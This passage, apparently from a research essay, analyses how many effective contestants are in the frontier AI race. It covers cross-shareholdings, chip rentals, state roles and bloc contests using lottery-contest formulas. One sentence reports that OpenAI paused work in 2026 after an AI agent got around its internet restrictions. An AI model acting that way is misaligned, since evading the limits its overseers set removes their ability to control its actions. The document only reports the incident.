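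Most developers use Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has invested in several of those developers. Mint's *How Nvidia’s investment juggernaut can jump from big to enormous* lists $30 billion invested in OpenAI, a commitment to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and holdings in SpaceX and Safe Superintelligence. The Anthropic commitment was part of a November 2025 deal in which Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

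| Investor | Developer | Stake | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7%, no votes | November 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7%, no votes | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% | September 2026 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 3.5% | Early 2026 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to about 2.9% | November 2025 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to about 1.4% | November 2025 |

The last three percentages are rough estimates, calculated by dividing each investment by the developer's valuation at the time. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Google all bought more Anthropic shares in a private sale when the company listed. Microsoft's share of OpenAI was about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and has been shrinking since.

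Amazon's 14.7% stake understates its interest in Anthropic because Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares at about $2 or $5 each, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so far above the conversion prices that the notes gain and lose value almost exactly as shares would. Amazon's exposure is therefore close to the 23.8% it would own after converting all the notes. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

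### What a stake does to effort

A contestant that owns part of a rival loses less when the rival wins. Suppose each contestant values its own winnings in full and its rivals' winnings with a weight of λ (lambda), which is 0.15 if it owns 15% of each of them. It wins with probability pᵢ and some rival wins with probability 1 − pᵢ, so its expected payoff is

V·pᵢ + λV(1 − pᵢ) − xᵢ = λV + (1 − λ)V·pᵢ − xᵢ

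The contestant receives the first term, λV, whatever it spends. The rest is an ordinary contest with a prize of (1 − λ)V, so in the lottery contest each contestant spends

(1 − λ)V(n − 1)/n²

With two contestants and λ = 0.15, each spends 0.2125V instead of 0.25V, and their chances of winning remain equal. Shared ownership of this kind acts like a smaller prize rather than fewer contestants, until λ reaches one and nobody has any reason to spend. The derivation assumes only that somebody always wins, so the same scaling applies to the all-pay auction, where total spending averages (1 − λ)V.

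The weight λ also has a counterpart in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds and e is enmity. A weight of 0.15 therefore corresponds to an enmity of 0.85. When no team knows any team's capability and µ is 1, this lowers the probability of disaster with two teams from 50% to 41%. (Enmity can also come from ideology or personal dislike, which shares do nothing to reduce.)

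In practice, the stakes mostly run one way. Google owns a good part of Anthropic, but Anthropic owns no comparable part of Google. If Google spends more, it takes some of its extra chance of winning from Anthropic, and only that portion costs it anything as a shareholder. With Google's effort as x_G and Anthropic's as x_A, Google's stopping condition becomes

V(X − x_G − λx_A)/X² = 1

The other contestants keep the old condition. If they are otherwise alike, Google spends 1 − λ times as much as each of them, and total spending is

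V(n − λ − 1)/(n − λ)

This is the total for n − λ equal contestants, so a one-way stake does act like a fractional reduction in the count. A 13.7% stake in one rival reduces the count by 0.137.

The table compares the cases for five contestants:

| Case | All spend together | Each spends |
|---|---|---|
| No shared ownership | 0.80V | 0.16V |
| All put a weight of 0.15 on all rivals | 0.68V | 0.136V |
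| One owns 13.7% of one rival | 0.794V | 0.141V (the owner), 0.163V (the others) |
| Two merge into one | 0.75V | 0.1875V |

A merger makes each remaining contestant try harder, while mutual shareholdings make all contestants reduce their effort. Treating a group of partly linked developers as a single contestant therefore gives the wrong direction, as well as the wrong size, for the change in each developer's effort.

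Alibaba and Moonshot may be a stronger case than Google and Anthropic. Both were among the four developers within six months of the frontier in August 2026. Alibaba disclosed in its 2024 annual report that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot. If it still held that much, the count would fall from 4 to 3.64, but later funding rounds have probably diluted the stake.

### Do minority shareholders compete less hard?

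One objection to this arithmetic is that minority shareholders don't control the companies they invest in. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, whose founders keep control through a separate class of shares. This is a good reason to think Anthropic will compete with Google as hard as it would without the investment. It is a weaker reason to think Google will compete as hard with Anthropic, because Google doesn't need votes at Anthropic to ease off on Gemini.

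Control matters more when an outside investor owns shares in two rivals. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, separate a shareholder's financial interest from its influence over decisions. If the managers of company A act for their shareholders in proportion to each one's influence, the weight they put on company B's profits is

λ = Σγₖbₖ / Σγₖaₖ

Here γₖ is shareholder k's influence over A, and aₖ and bₖ are its shares of the profits of A and B. If Nvidia alone controlled OpenAI, OpenAI would put a weight λ of about 0.8 on Anthropic's winnings (2.9% divided by 3.5%), and most of their rivalry would disappear. If Nvidia has no influence, its stakes add nothing to λ. The result therefore depends on γ, which outsiders can rarely observe.

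In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found the deals gave the investors some rights to be consulted, some control or exclusivity rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers also had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could harm competition, but did not measure whether any company had competed less hard.

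In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired even material influence over Anthropic. It dropped its review of Amazon's investment in Anthropic because the deal was too small in the UK to qualify. These decisions support counting the developers separately, but they settle only whether merger law applied and give little evidence of how hard an investor competes with a company it partly owns.

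The closest measurements of how shared ownership affects competition come from other industries, where economists have argued for years about investment funds that own shares in several competitors. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that these holdings raised US airline ticket prices by about 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline evidence and traced the correlation between common ownership and prices to airlines' market shares rather than to who owned them. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies taking their shareholders' other holdings into account.

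This evidence is about prices, and no comparable study exists for spending in an AI race. Such a study would be hard to do because the model predicts that Google's stake lowers its effort by about 12% with five equal contestants, far less than the typical error in Epoch's benchmark-based estimates of training compute.

λ can reasonably range from zero to the size of Google's stake in Anthropic, so the two firms together count as between 1.86 and 2 contestants. Counting them as one would be a much larger error than ignoring the stake.

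### Renting chips to a rival

Developers also supply one another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built to train Grok. It has over 220,000 chips, and Anthropic planned to use it mainly to serve Claude's customers, according to *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* in Tom's Hardware.

The contract has since grown. Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire* values it at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Google is paying another $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, from October 2026 to June 2029.

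Because of these contracts, chip ownership is a misleading measure of effort. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but the computing there is part of Anthropic's effort, and crediting it to both companies would count the same chips twice.

SpaceX also gives up rental income on every chip it uses for Grok. Musk told SpaceX engineers that wasting chips was a firing offence and warned that renting them out might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

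The lottery contest gives a rule for when a developer should stop competing and rent out its chips instead. Everyone faces roughly the same market price for a chip, but some developers get more out of it than others. By the earlier cut-off for competing against two equal leaders, a developer that gets less than half as much from each chip as the leaders do is better off renting all its chips to them.

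Nobody outside SpaceX can say how close it is to that point. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX made the deal partly for technical reasons, because it had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres and the chips did not match. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) compares xAI to a property trust that earns its income from rent. But xAI still looks like a contestant, because it was only about seven months behind the leader in August 2026 and SpaceX was keeping Colossus 2 largely for its own use.

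Rent differs from a shareholding because a tenant owes rent whether or not it wins the race. Rent can still shrink the landlord's prize, which is the difference between what the landlord earns by winning and by losing. Suppose SpaceX would earn $100 billion by winning and $30 billion by losing, a prize of $70 billion. If it could earn a further $20 billion in rent only by losing, because a winning SpaceX would need the chips itself, the prize would fall to $50 billion.

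A developer that rents chips from a rival takes on a different risk. From the end of 2026, either side can end Google's contract with 90 days' notice. The rival could use such a clause to limit the developer's effort, which would weaken condition 1 for a developer without enough chips elsewhere. This matters less for Google, which has plenty of its own chips.

### Microsoft and Nvidia

Microsoft and Nvidia each invest in frontier developers, supply them and build models of their own. They are hard to place in any list of contestants, and the four conditions give a clearer answer than their size does:

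| Condition | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chooses its own effort | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Gains if it wins | Yes, but it also gains if OpenAI wins | Doubtful |
| 3. Has a real chance of winning | Not yet | Not yet |
| 4. Rivals react to it | Mainly as a supplier | Mainly as a supplier |

Microsoft has fully met condition 1 only since October 2025, when a new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI on its own. Suleyman, whom it hired from Inflection, leads its work on building models. But in August 2026, no Microsoft model was within a year of the frontier on Epoch's index.

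Microsoft also has less to gain from beating OpenAI than an unconnected developer would. Besides its 24% stake, it has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, as MarketBeat's *Why OpenAI’s IPO Plans Could Be a Massive Win for Microsoft* (2026) explains. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of the total.

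For now, Microsoft is best left out of n as a developer and treated as separate from OpenAI, which it does not control. If its models caught up with the frontier, it would count as 0.76 of a contestant in total spending because of its stake in OpenAI, and the licence and revenue share would lower that figure further.

Nvidia is easier to exclude, although it develops the Nemotron family of open models and passed the 10²⁵ FLOP test in mid-2025. It sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, and it would lose much of that business if it won and its customers gave up. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the latest quarter alone, according to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia pumps over 40 billion dollars into AI partners* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that the company wanted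 to support "all" the developers of foundation models instead of picking winners. Nvidia has also guaranteed $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, so it would have to pay if OpenAI could not.

Nvidia affects the model through the developers' unit costs, cᵢ. If it raises chip prices by 10% for everyone, and chips are the only cost, the contestants spend the same amount, get about 9% less computing, and have the same chances of winning as before. If it gives one developer lower prices or earlier deliveries, that developer's costs fall relative to its rivals', and the effective number of contestants changes even though nobody has joined or left.

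## Counting states

Shareholdings and supply contracts leave most developers as separate contestants, but much writing on AI and security skips the developers and describes a race between the United States and China. The argument for this count has four premises:

1. The largest gains from winning are military and economic power, and these go to states.
2. States control what developers need, such as chips, energy and export licences.
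3. States can direct their developers or stop them.
4. Only the United States and China have developers near the frontier.

If all four hold, the contestants are states and there are two of them.

The first premise gives states a reason to want to win the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, argue that whoever controls transformative AI could dominate rivals to a degree that few past arms races allowed. But a company can want the profits from winning, so this premise adds states to the list of contestants without removing any developer.

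The second premise doesn't rule out developers as contestants either. A government that restricts chips changes a developer's unit costs, much as Nvidia does when it raises prices, but the developer still decides how much to spend. Only the third premise bears on condition 1, choosing one's own effort, so most of the argument depends on that premise.

The lottery contest predicts total spending of 0.5V for two contestants, compared with 0.9V for the ten developers within a year of the frontier in August 2026. But V also changes when the contestants are states instead of developers. If winning is worth $1 trillion to a developer and $5 trillion to a state, the ten developers spend $0.9 trillion in total and the two states spend $2.5 trillion.

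### Models with two players

In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader and a laggard do research in each period. Each discovery brings an immediate benefit but may harm both, and the first to reach transformative AI gains while the other loses. The leader can offer to share some discoveries if the laggard gives up the dangerous research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

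Whether the bargain works depends on how far the laggard trails the leader. When minor advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When minor advances bring more benefit and being first matters a great deal, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader into a deal. Sharing works better than cash because it keeps the laggard able to resume the race. A leader paying cash would stop if it got far enough ahead, and the laggard can foresee this.

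A third contestant would complicate this bargain, because if a developer or state outside the deal could continue the dangerous research, the leader would be giving away discoveries and still have to race.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) also uses two players, described as "firms or states". It revises the model by Armstrong and colleagues so that a small lead improves a player's odds without guaranteeing a win. In this version, when capabilities are made public, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut more corners. Armstrong and colleagues had found that public information could be more dangerous than private information, but Emery and colleagues find that this holds only when a small lead is nearly decisive.

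In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two "sovereign agents" deciding when to deploy AGI. Let A be the value of AGI, q the probability that it is safe, D each player's loss in a catastrophe, I the cost of deploying and S the share of A that goes to the player who deploys second. The payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)qA − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: SqA − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A player prefers to lead once A exceeds I/((1 − 2S)q), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if A exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

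Suppose I = 1, q = 0.8 and S = 0. A player deploys once A reaches 1.25, but deployment is worthwhile only when A is above 3.75 if D is 10, or above 26.25 if D is 100. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without delaying anyone. Sharing the prize can close this region. For example, with D = 10 and S = 0.4, both thresholds are 6.25.

The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the player does not. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain two states only if each still believes the other might hold back.

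In the winner-take-all case, adding players does not change Tan's deployment threshold, because a follower gets nothing however many followers there are. It does change the estimate of social harm, which Tan calculates as 2D by adding up the players' losses. The same sum for ten developers would give 10D. The value at stake does not grow fivefold when an analyst counts ten developers instead of two states, so D has to be re-estimated for each count.

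### What "Racing to Ruin" keeps with more players

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and suggests in a footnote that the players could also be states, such as the United States and China. Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever, and only the leader's technology level affects that risk.

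A firm gains from continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the rate at which disaster may strike. The model has a floor, the level at which a monopolist would stop, and a ceiling, the level at which a firm tied with its rival would no longer gain from continuing even if the rival stood still. When each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the ceiling, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too.

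Another footnote extends the argument for the ceiling to any number of firms. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows the others will see it stop, each of those firms knows the same about the rest, and so on down to the last firm, which prefers to stop anyway. The footnote does not extend the floor or the later results about delayed information and distrust.

The ceiling exists for any number of firms, but its height can depend on n. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms split a prize that grows at rate β, and γ measures how strongly a lead shifts the split. The risk of disaster starts at a rate h and grows at rate κ. The same calculation for n equal rivals puts the ceiling at

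ln[(β + γ(n − 1)/n)/h]/κ

One of the paper's charts uses the illustrative values β = 0.3, γ = 1, h = 0.2 and κ = 0.4. With these values, the ceiling is 3.5 units of time for two rivals and 4.3 for five, and the probability of disaster before the ceiling is 78% for two and 89% for five. An analyst who used them but counted two states instead of five developers would predict an earlier stop.

Detecting that a rival has stopped may be a bigger problem for states than for companies. In the model, if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race forever. A government would find it hard to prove that it had stopped a secret programme. The model also treats stops as permanent, whereas real developers can resume after a few weeks.

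### What governments could stop in 2026

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a developer from selling a model. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the ban was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

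Anthropic disagreed but complied. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes its complaint that it had seen only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around its safeguards. But the government had more trouble controlling how Anthropic's models were used than getting them disabled. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist.

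The June order restricted access to finished models but did not set Anthropic's training budget. By November, a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had the top score on Epoch's index.

The main training pauses of 2026 were the developers' own decisions. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

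Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It was not legally enforceable, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering making it binding. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board reviews by the end of January. These milestones do not limit what a company spends on training.

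Stafford and Trager describe China's government and technology sector as already tightly linked, which is the usual reason for counting China as one contestant. Beijing does have power over AI releases and over inputs such as chips. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public any generative AI that could influence opinion. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

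Neither case shows Beijing choosing how much a developer spends on training. In August 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax had competing models and were all within about 13 months of the frontier. A government could run parallel teams on purpose, but counting these five developers as one contestant would require evidence that they share a budget, and little such evidence is public. The third premise is therefore well supported if it means that either state can stop a release, but poorly supported if it means that a state directs a developer's effort.

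There is better evidence that the two governments meet condition 4, because they plainly react to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models while continuing to compete.

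On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Beijing objected to the restrictions and that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety. Trump, however, opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

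A state may not be a single decision-maker either. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that officials in Beijing attribute the new chip curbs to divisions within the US administration. A model that counts the United States as one player leaves out such divisions.

### Contestant, sponsor or designer

A government can take part in a contest without being a contestant. It is a contestant if it sets the budget of a project and competes for the prize itself. It is a sponsor if it helps a developer that makes its own decisions, and a designer if it sets the rules or influences how many others can enter. One government can do all three at once, so it makes more sense to assign roles to its policies:

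| Policy | Role | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Sponsor | Lowers one developer's unit cost and leaves n unchanged |
| Nationalisation | Contestant | The state sets the budget, and developers it merges become one |
| Chip export controls | Designer, favouring one side | Raise foreign developers' unit costs and may keep some out |
| Ordering a model off the market | Designer | Reduces what the developer can earn from it |

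Sponsorship can raise spending without changing the number of contestants. Suppose two equal developers are in different countries, and one government pays 20% of its developer's costs. That developer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%, and total spending, including the subsidy, rises from 0.5V to 0.56V. If the other government matches the subsidy, each developer's chance returns to 50% and total spending reaches 0.625V. A sponsor that keeps adjusting its subsidy in response to the other government is close to being a contestant.

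Export controls can change the number of contestants. Suppose two leaders have unit costs of 1 and a foreign follower has unit costs of 1.5, which gives the follower a 14% chance of winning. The three spend a total of 0.61V. If export controls push the follower's costs above 2, it drops out and the total falls to 0.5V, even though each leader's spending rises slightly, from 0.245V to 0.25V.

Nationalisation reduces the number of contestants only if the state sets a common budget. A government that bought two laboratories and left them to compete for the prize with separate budgets would own two contestants.

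### Races in simulation games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, working towards AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

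Three kinds of race emerged, and the governments' choices largely determined which:

- **Between companies.** This happened especially when governments gave companies broad autonomy. In the United States that choice often followed party lines and could change abruptly after an election.
- **Between companies with state backing.** Most games included this kind of race. Governments funded companies, bought their services or formed partnerships with them.
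- **Between states.** A large minority of games reached this point. It often required nationalisation, because the companies were ahead in research, and governments usually attempted this late in the game.

The number of independent decision-makers could change during a game. The Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned their moves jointly without being told to. American companies usually sided with their government but were more likely than Chinese companies to act without its knowledge. Even in partnerships with the US government, they often kept the final decision on deployment.

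Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped design the games, ran them, and decided whether attempts at nationalisation succeeded. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, so phrases like "most games" are based partly on memory. No team delayed its final deployment over safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The real developers' pauses in 2026 are a reason not to treat the games as forecasts, though pausing training for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a win.

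The games cannot show that there are two state contestants, because the designers included only two states. The designers tried other teams in early versions, but teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had authority over those doing it had few options and rarely affected the outcome.

### Other states

The UK, France, the Gulf states, Japan and South Korea are candidates for a third state contestant, but all eleven developers in the August 2026 table were American or Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent sets its budget. France has Mistral, which passed the 10²⁵ FLOP test in mid-2025 but was not in the table.

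The others matter more as sponsors and suppliers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need and has funded domestic teams to build a national model. Japan supplies materials and equipment for making chips. Each can affect developers' costs, but that does not give it a frontier developer of its own.

If the two leading states have equal unit costs, any other state could become a contestant by getting its own below twice that level, and several states could pool their money, energy and researchers to do so. In late 2026, though, two is still the better count of states with frontier developers.

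### A single Western project

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their frontier work into one project, often comparing it to the Manhattan Project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) consider how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. They find the overall case unclear and tentatively oppose merging.

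A single project would end racing among Western developers, and a larger lead over China might give it time to be careful. But China might see the project as a threat and speed up. The government would probably protect one project better against theft, though the project would also be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power, because the project would have no Western competitors and fewer outsiders would have access to the most advanced systems.

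The lottery contest gives another reason for caution. Suppose the four developers within six months of the frontier in August 2026 were equal, and the two American ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, merged. Total spending would fall from 0.75V to 0.67V, but Moonshot and Alibaba would each spend 0.22V instead of 0.19V. The Americans' combined chance of winning would drop from 50% to 33%. To keep it at 50%, the merged project would need unit costs a third lower than before, perhaps by sharing chips and research.

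China might respond by merging its own developers. Total spending would then fall to 0.5V, but each side would spend 0.25V, more than any of the four developers spent before. The race would also have two contestants, which can be the most dangerous number in Polborn's model.

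## Counting blocs of firms and states

A bloc consists of a state and the developers whose success benefits it and whose inputs it partly controls. The United States and China are each better described as a bloc than as a single merged project or a set of unconnected companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, but both benefit when the US government restricts the chips that Chinese developers can use. The government gains tax revenue and military strength whichever company wins.

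Nobody sets a common budget for a bloc, so it fails condition 1 and can't count as one contestant. But its developers aren't fully independent either, because when one of them wins, the others may gain too. How many contestants a bloc counts as depends on how much the others gain.

### When members divide the prize

Economists study this situation as a group contest. *Collective Rent Dissipation* (Nitzan, 1991) models several groups competing for one prize, with each member choosing its own effort. The winning group divides a fixed fraction a of the prize among its members in proportion to their effort, and the rest equally.

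If a = 1, a firm that made a third of its bloc's effort gets a third of the prize. A one-in-three chance of the whole prize is worth the same on average, so a = 1 also describes a bloc in which the winning firm keeps everything.

Suppose there are n firms in G blocs of m firms each. Firm i spends xᵢ, its bloc spends X_g in total, and everyone together spends X. In the lottery contest, the firm's expected profit is

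V[a·xᵢ/X + (1 − a)·X_g/(mX)] − xᵢ

One more dollar raises the firm's own share of total effort by (X − xᵢ)/X² and its bloc's share by (X − X_g)/X². The firm stops spending when

V[a(X − xᵢ)/X² + (1 − a)(X − X_g)/(mX²)] = 1

If all firms are alike, xᵢ is X/n and X_g is X/G, which gives total effort of

V[a(1 − 1/n) + (1 − a)(1 − 1/G)/m]

The first term is the usual total for n separate contestants. The second is the total for G contestants, divided by m because each firm gets only 1/m of what its bloc wins.

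Eight equal firms in two blocs of four spend a total of 0.875V if the winning firm keeps the whole prize, the same total as without blocs. If the winning bloc shares the prize equally among its members, the total falls to 0.125V, because each firm pays the full cost of its effort but gets a quarter of the benefit. With a = 0.5, the total is 0.5V.

The sharing rule also determines whether total effort rises or falls when more firms join. With two blocs, the formula simplifies to V[a + (1 − 2a)/n]. At a = 0.75, going from four firms to sixteen raises total effort from 0.63V to 0.72V. At a = 0.25, the same change lowers it from 0.38V to 0.28V. Adding firms raises total effort only if bloc members share little of the prize equally, which Simeonov (2020), in *Essays in Contest Theory*, describes as one of Nitzan's more interesting results.

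Real blocs differ in size. The ten developers within a year of the frontier in August 2026 were six American firms and four Chinese ones. The total for blocs of any size, as long as all of them compete, is

V[a + (G(1 − a) − 1)/n]

How the firms divide into blocs affects who wins, but not this total. If the ten firms were equally efficient and each kept what it won, the American bloc would win 60% of the time. If each bloc instead split its prize equally among its firms, the American bloc would win only 40% of the time, because each American firm would get a sixth of its bloc's prize and each Chinese firm a quarter.

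Economists call this the group-size paradox. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of laboratory experiments, finds no support for it. In every experiment that varied group size, larger groups won more often, even where the theory predicted otherwise. So I would not conclude from the 40% figure that having more developers is a handicap.

### When every member benefits in full

Members of a bloc can share some gains without dividing them. If one American developer's lead protects the country from a hostile power's AI, it also protects that developer's American rivals. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990) analysed prizes of this kind in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*. In their example, as Simeonov reports it, a local authority will clean up pollution in one of two places, and everyone living in the chosen place gets the full benefit.

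With such a prize, a firm gets V whenever its bloc wins, so it stops spending when V(X − X_g)/X² = 1, where X is total effort and X_g is its bloc's effort. With G blocs, total effort is V(1 − 1/G), or half of one member's benefit when there are two blocs. The number of firms doesn't affect this total. If a fifth firm joined a bloc, the other four would together spend less by exactly the amount it contributed.

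The eight firms therefore spend 0.5V in total. They would spend the same amount if each bloc acted as one player competing for a prize to divide among its firms, since that is the ordinary lottery contest with n = 2. But if all four firms in a bloc enjoyed the benefit in full, a bloc acting as one player would be competing for 4V, and the two blocs would spend 2V in total.

Coordination inside each bloc can therefore raise or lower total effort. It lowers the total from 0.875V to 0.5V if the winning firm would otherwise keep everything, but raises it from 0.5V to 2V if everyone benefits in full, because it ends free-riding.

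### When blocs compete first and members afterwards

The two contests may happen in sequence. American developers might first compete with Chinese ones for leadership in AI, then with one another for the resulting customers and contracts. In *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* (working paper 1997, journal article 1998), Wärneryd compared such a two-level contest with a single contest among everyone and found that the two-level contest uses up fewer resources.

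Dasgupta and Gupta (2024), in *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests*, give the full calculation for two equal groups. With two blocs of four firms, the firms in the winning bloc compete for V, together spend 0.75V, and expect a profit of V/16 each. In the earlier contest between blocs, each firm therefore values its bloc's victory at V/16. Every member gets this benefit in full, so the eight firms together spend half of it, about 0.03V, on that contest. Total spending is about 0.78V.

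Nearly all of that effort goes into competition within each bloc. If the four members of each bloc instead compete first to represent it, and the two winners then compete for the prize, total effort is again 0.875V, but 0.5V of it now goes into the contest between blocs. In this model, a government that encouraged its developers to compete until one national champion remained would make the international race much more intense without reducing total effort.

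Postponing the rivalry at home is also hard to sustain. If both blocs postpone it, each firm expects a profit of 0.027V. If only one does, the other bloc wins 80% of the time and its firms expect 0.04V, so each bloc has a reason not to postpone. Dasgupta and Gupta find that in the only equilibrium, both blocs fight both contests at once, which leaves each firm with 0.016V.

The two-stage model assumes that effort against the other bloc is separate from effort against one's allies. This fits lobbying and marketing better than training, because a stronger AI model helps a developer against both foreign and domestic rivals. Nitzan's model, where the same dollar counts in both contests, better describes developers' spending on chips.

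### From total effort back to a count

The table converts each total into the number of independent, equal contestants that would spend the same amount in an ordinary lottery contest.

| Who gains when a bloc wins | Total effort of the eight firms | Independent contestants with the same total |
|---|---|---|
| The winning firm keeps everything | 0.875V | 8 |
| The bloc's members compete for the prize afterwards | 0.78V | 4.6 |
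| Half goes by effort, half equally | 0.5V | 2 |
| The bloc acts as one player | 0.5V | 2 |
| Every member gets the full benefit | 0.5V | 2 |
| Members share equally | 0.125V | 1.1 |

The same eight firms can count as anything from eight contestants to barely more than one. To choose among these counts, an analyst has to find out who would keep the gains. A better measure of capability could not determine the count, because the firms' chips and models are the same in every row.

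Blocs may also choose their sharing rules strategically. In Lee's 1995 extension of Nitzan's model, which Simeonov summarises, each group announces its rule before the contest. Two equal groups both choose a = 1, because a public promise to reward effort commits their members to spend heavily. But Nitzan and Ueda, in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, point out that outsiders often can't see how a group shares its winnings. A group then can't use its rule to deter rivals, so it picks the rule that best suits its own members given what the others spend. In the eight-firm example this is a = 0.5, the value at which a bloc spends as much as a single player would. Secrecy therefore lowers total spending from 0.875V to 0.5V.

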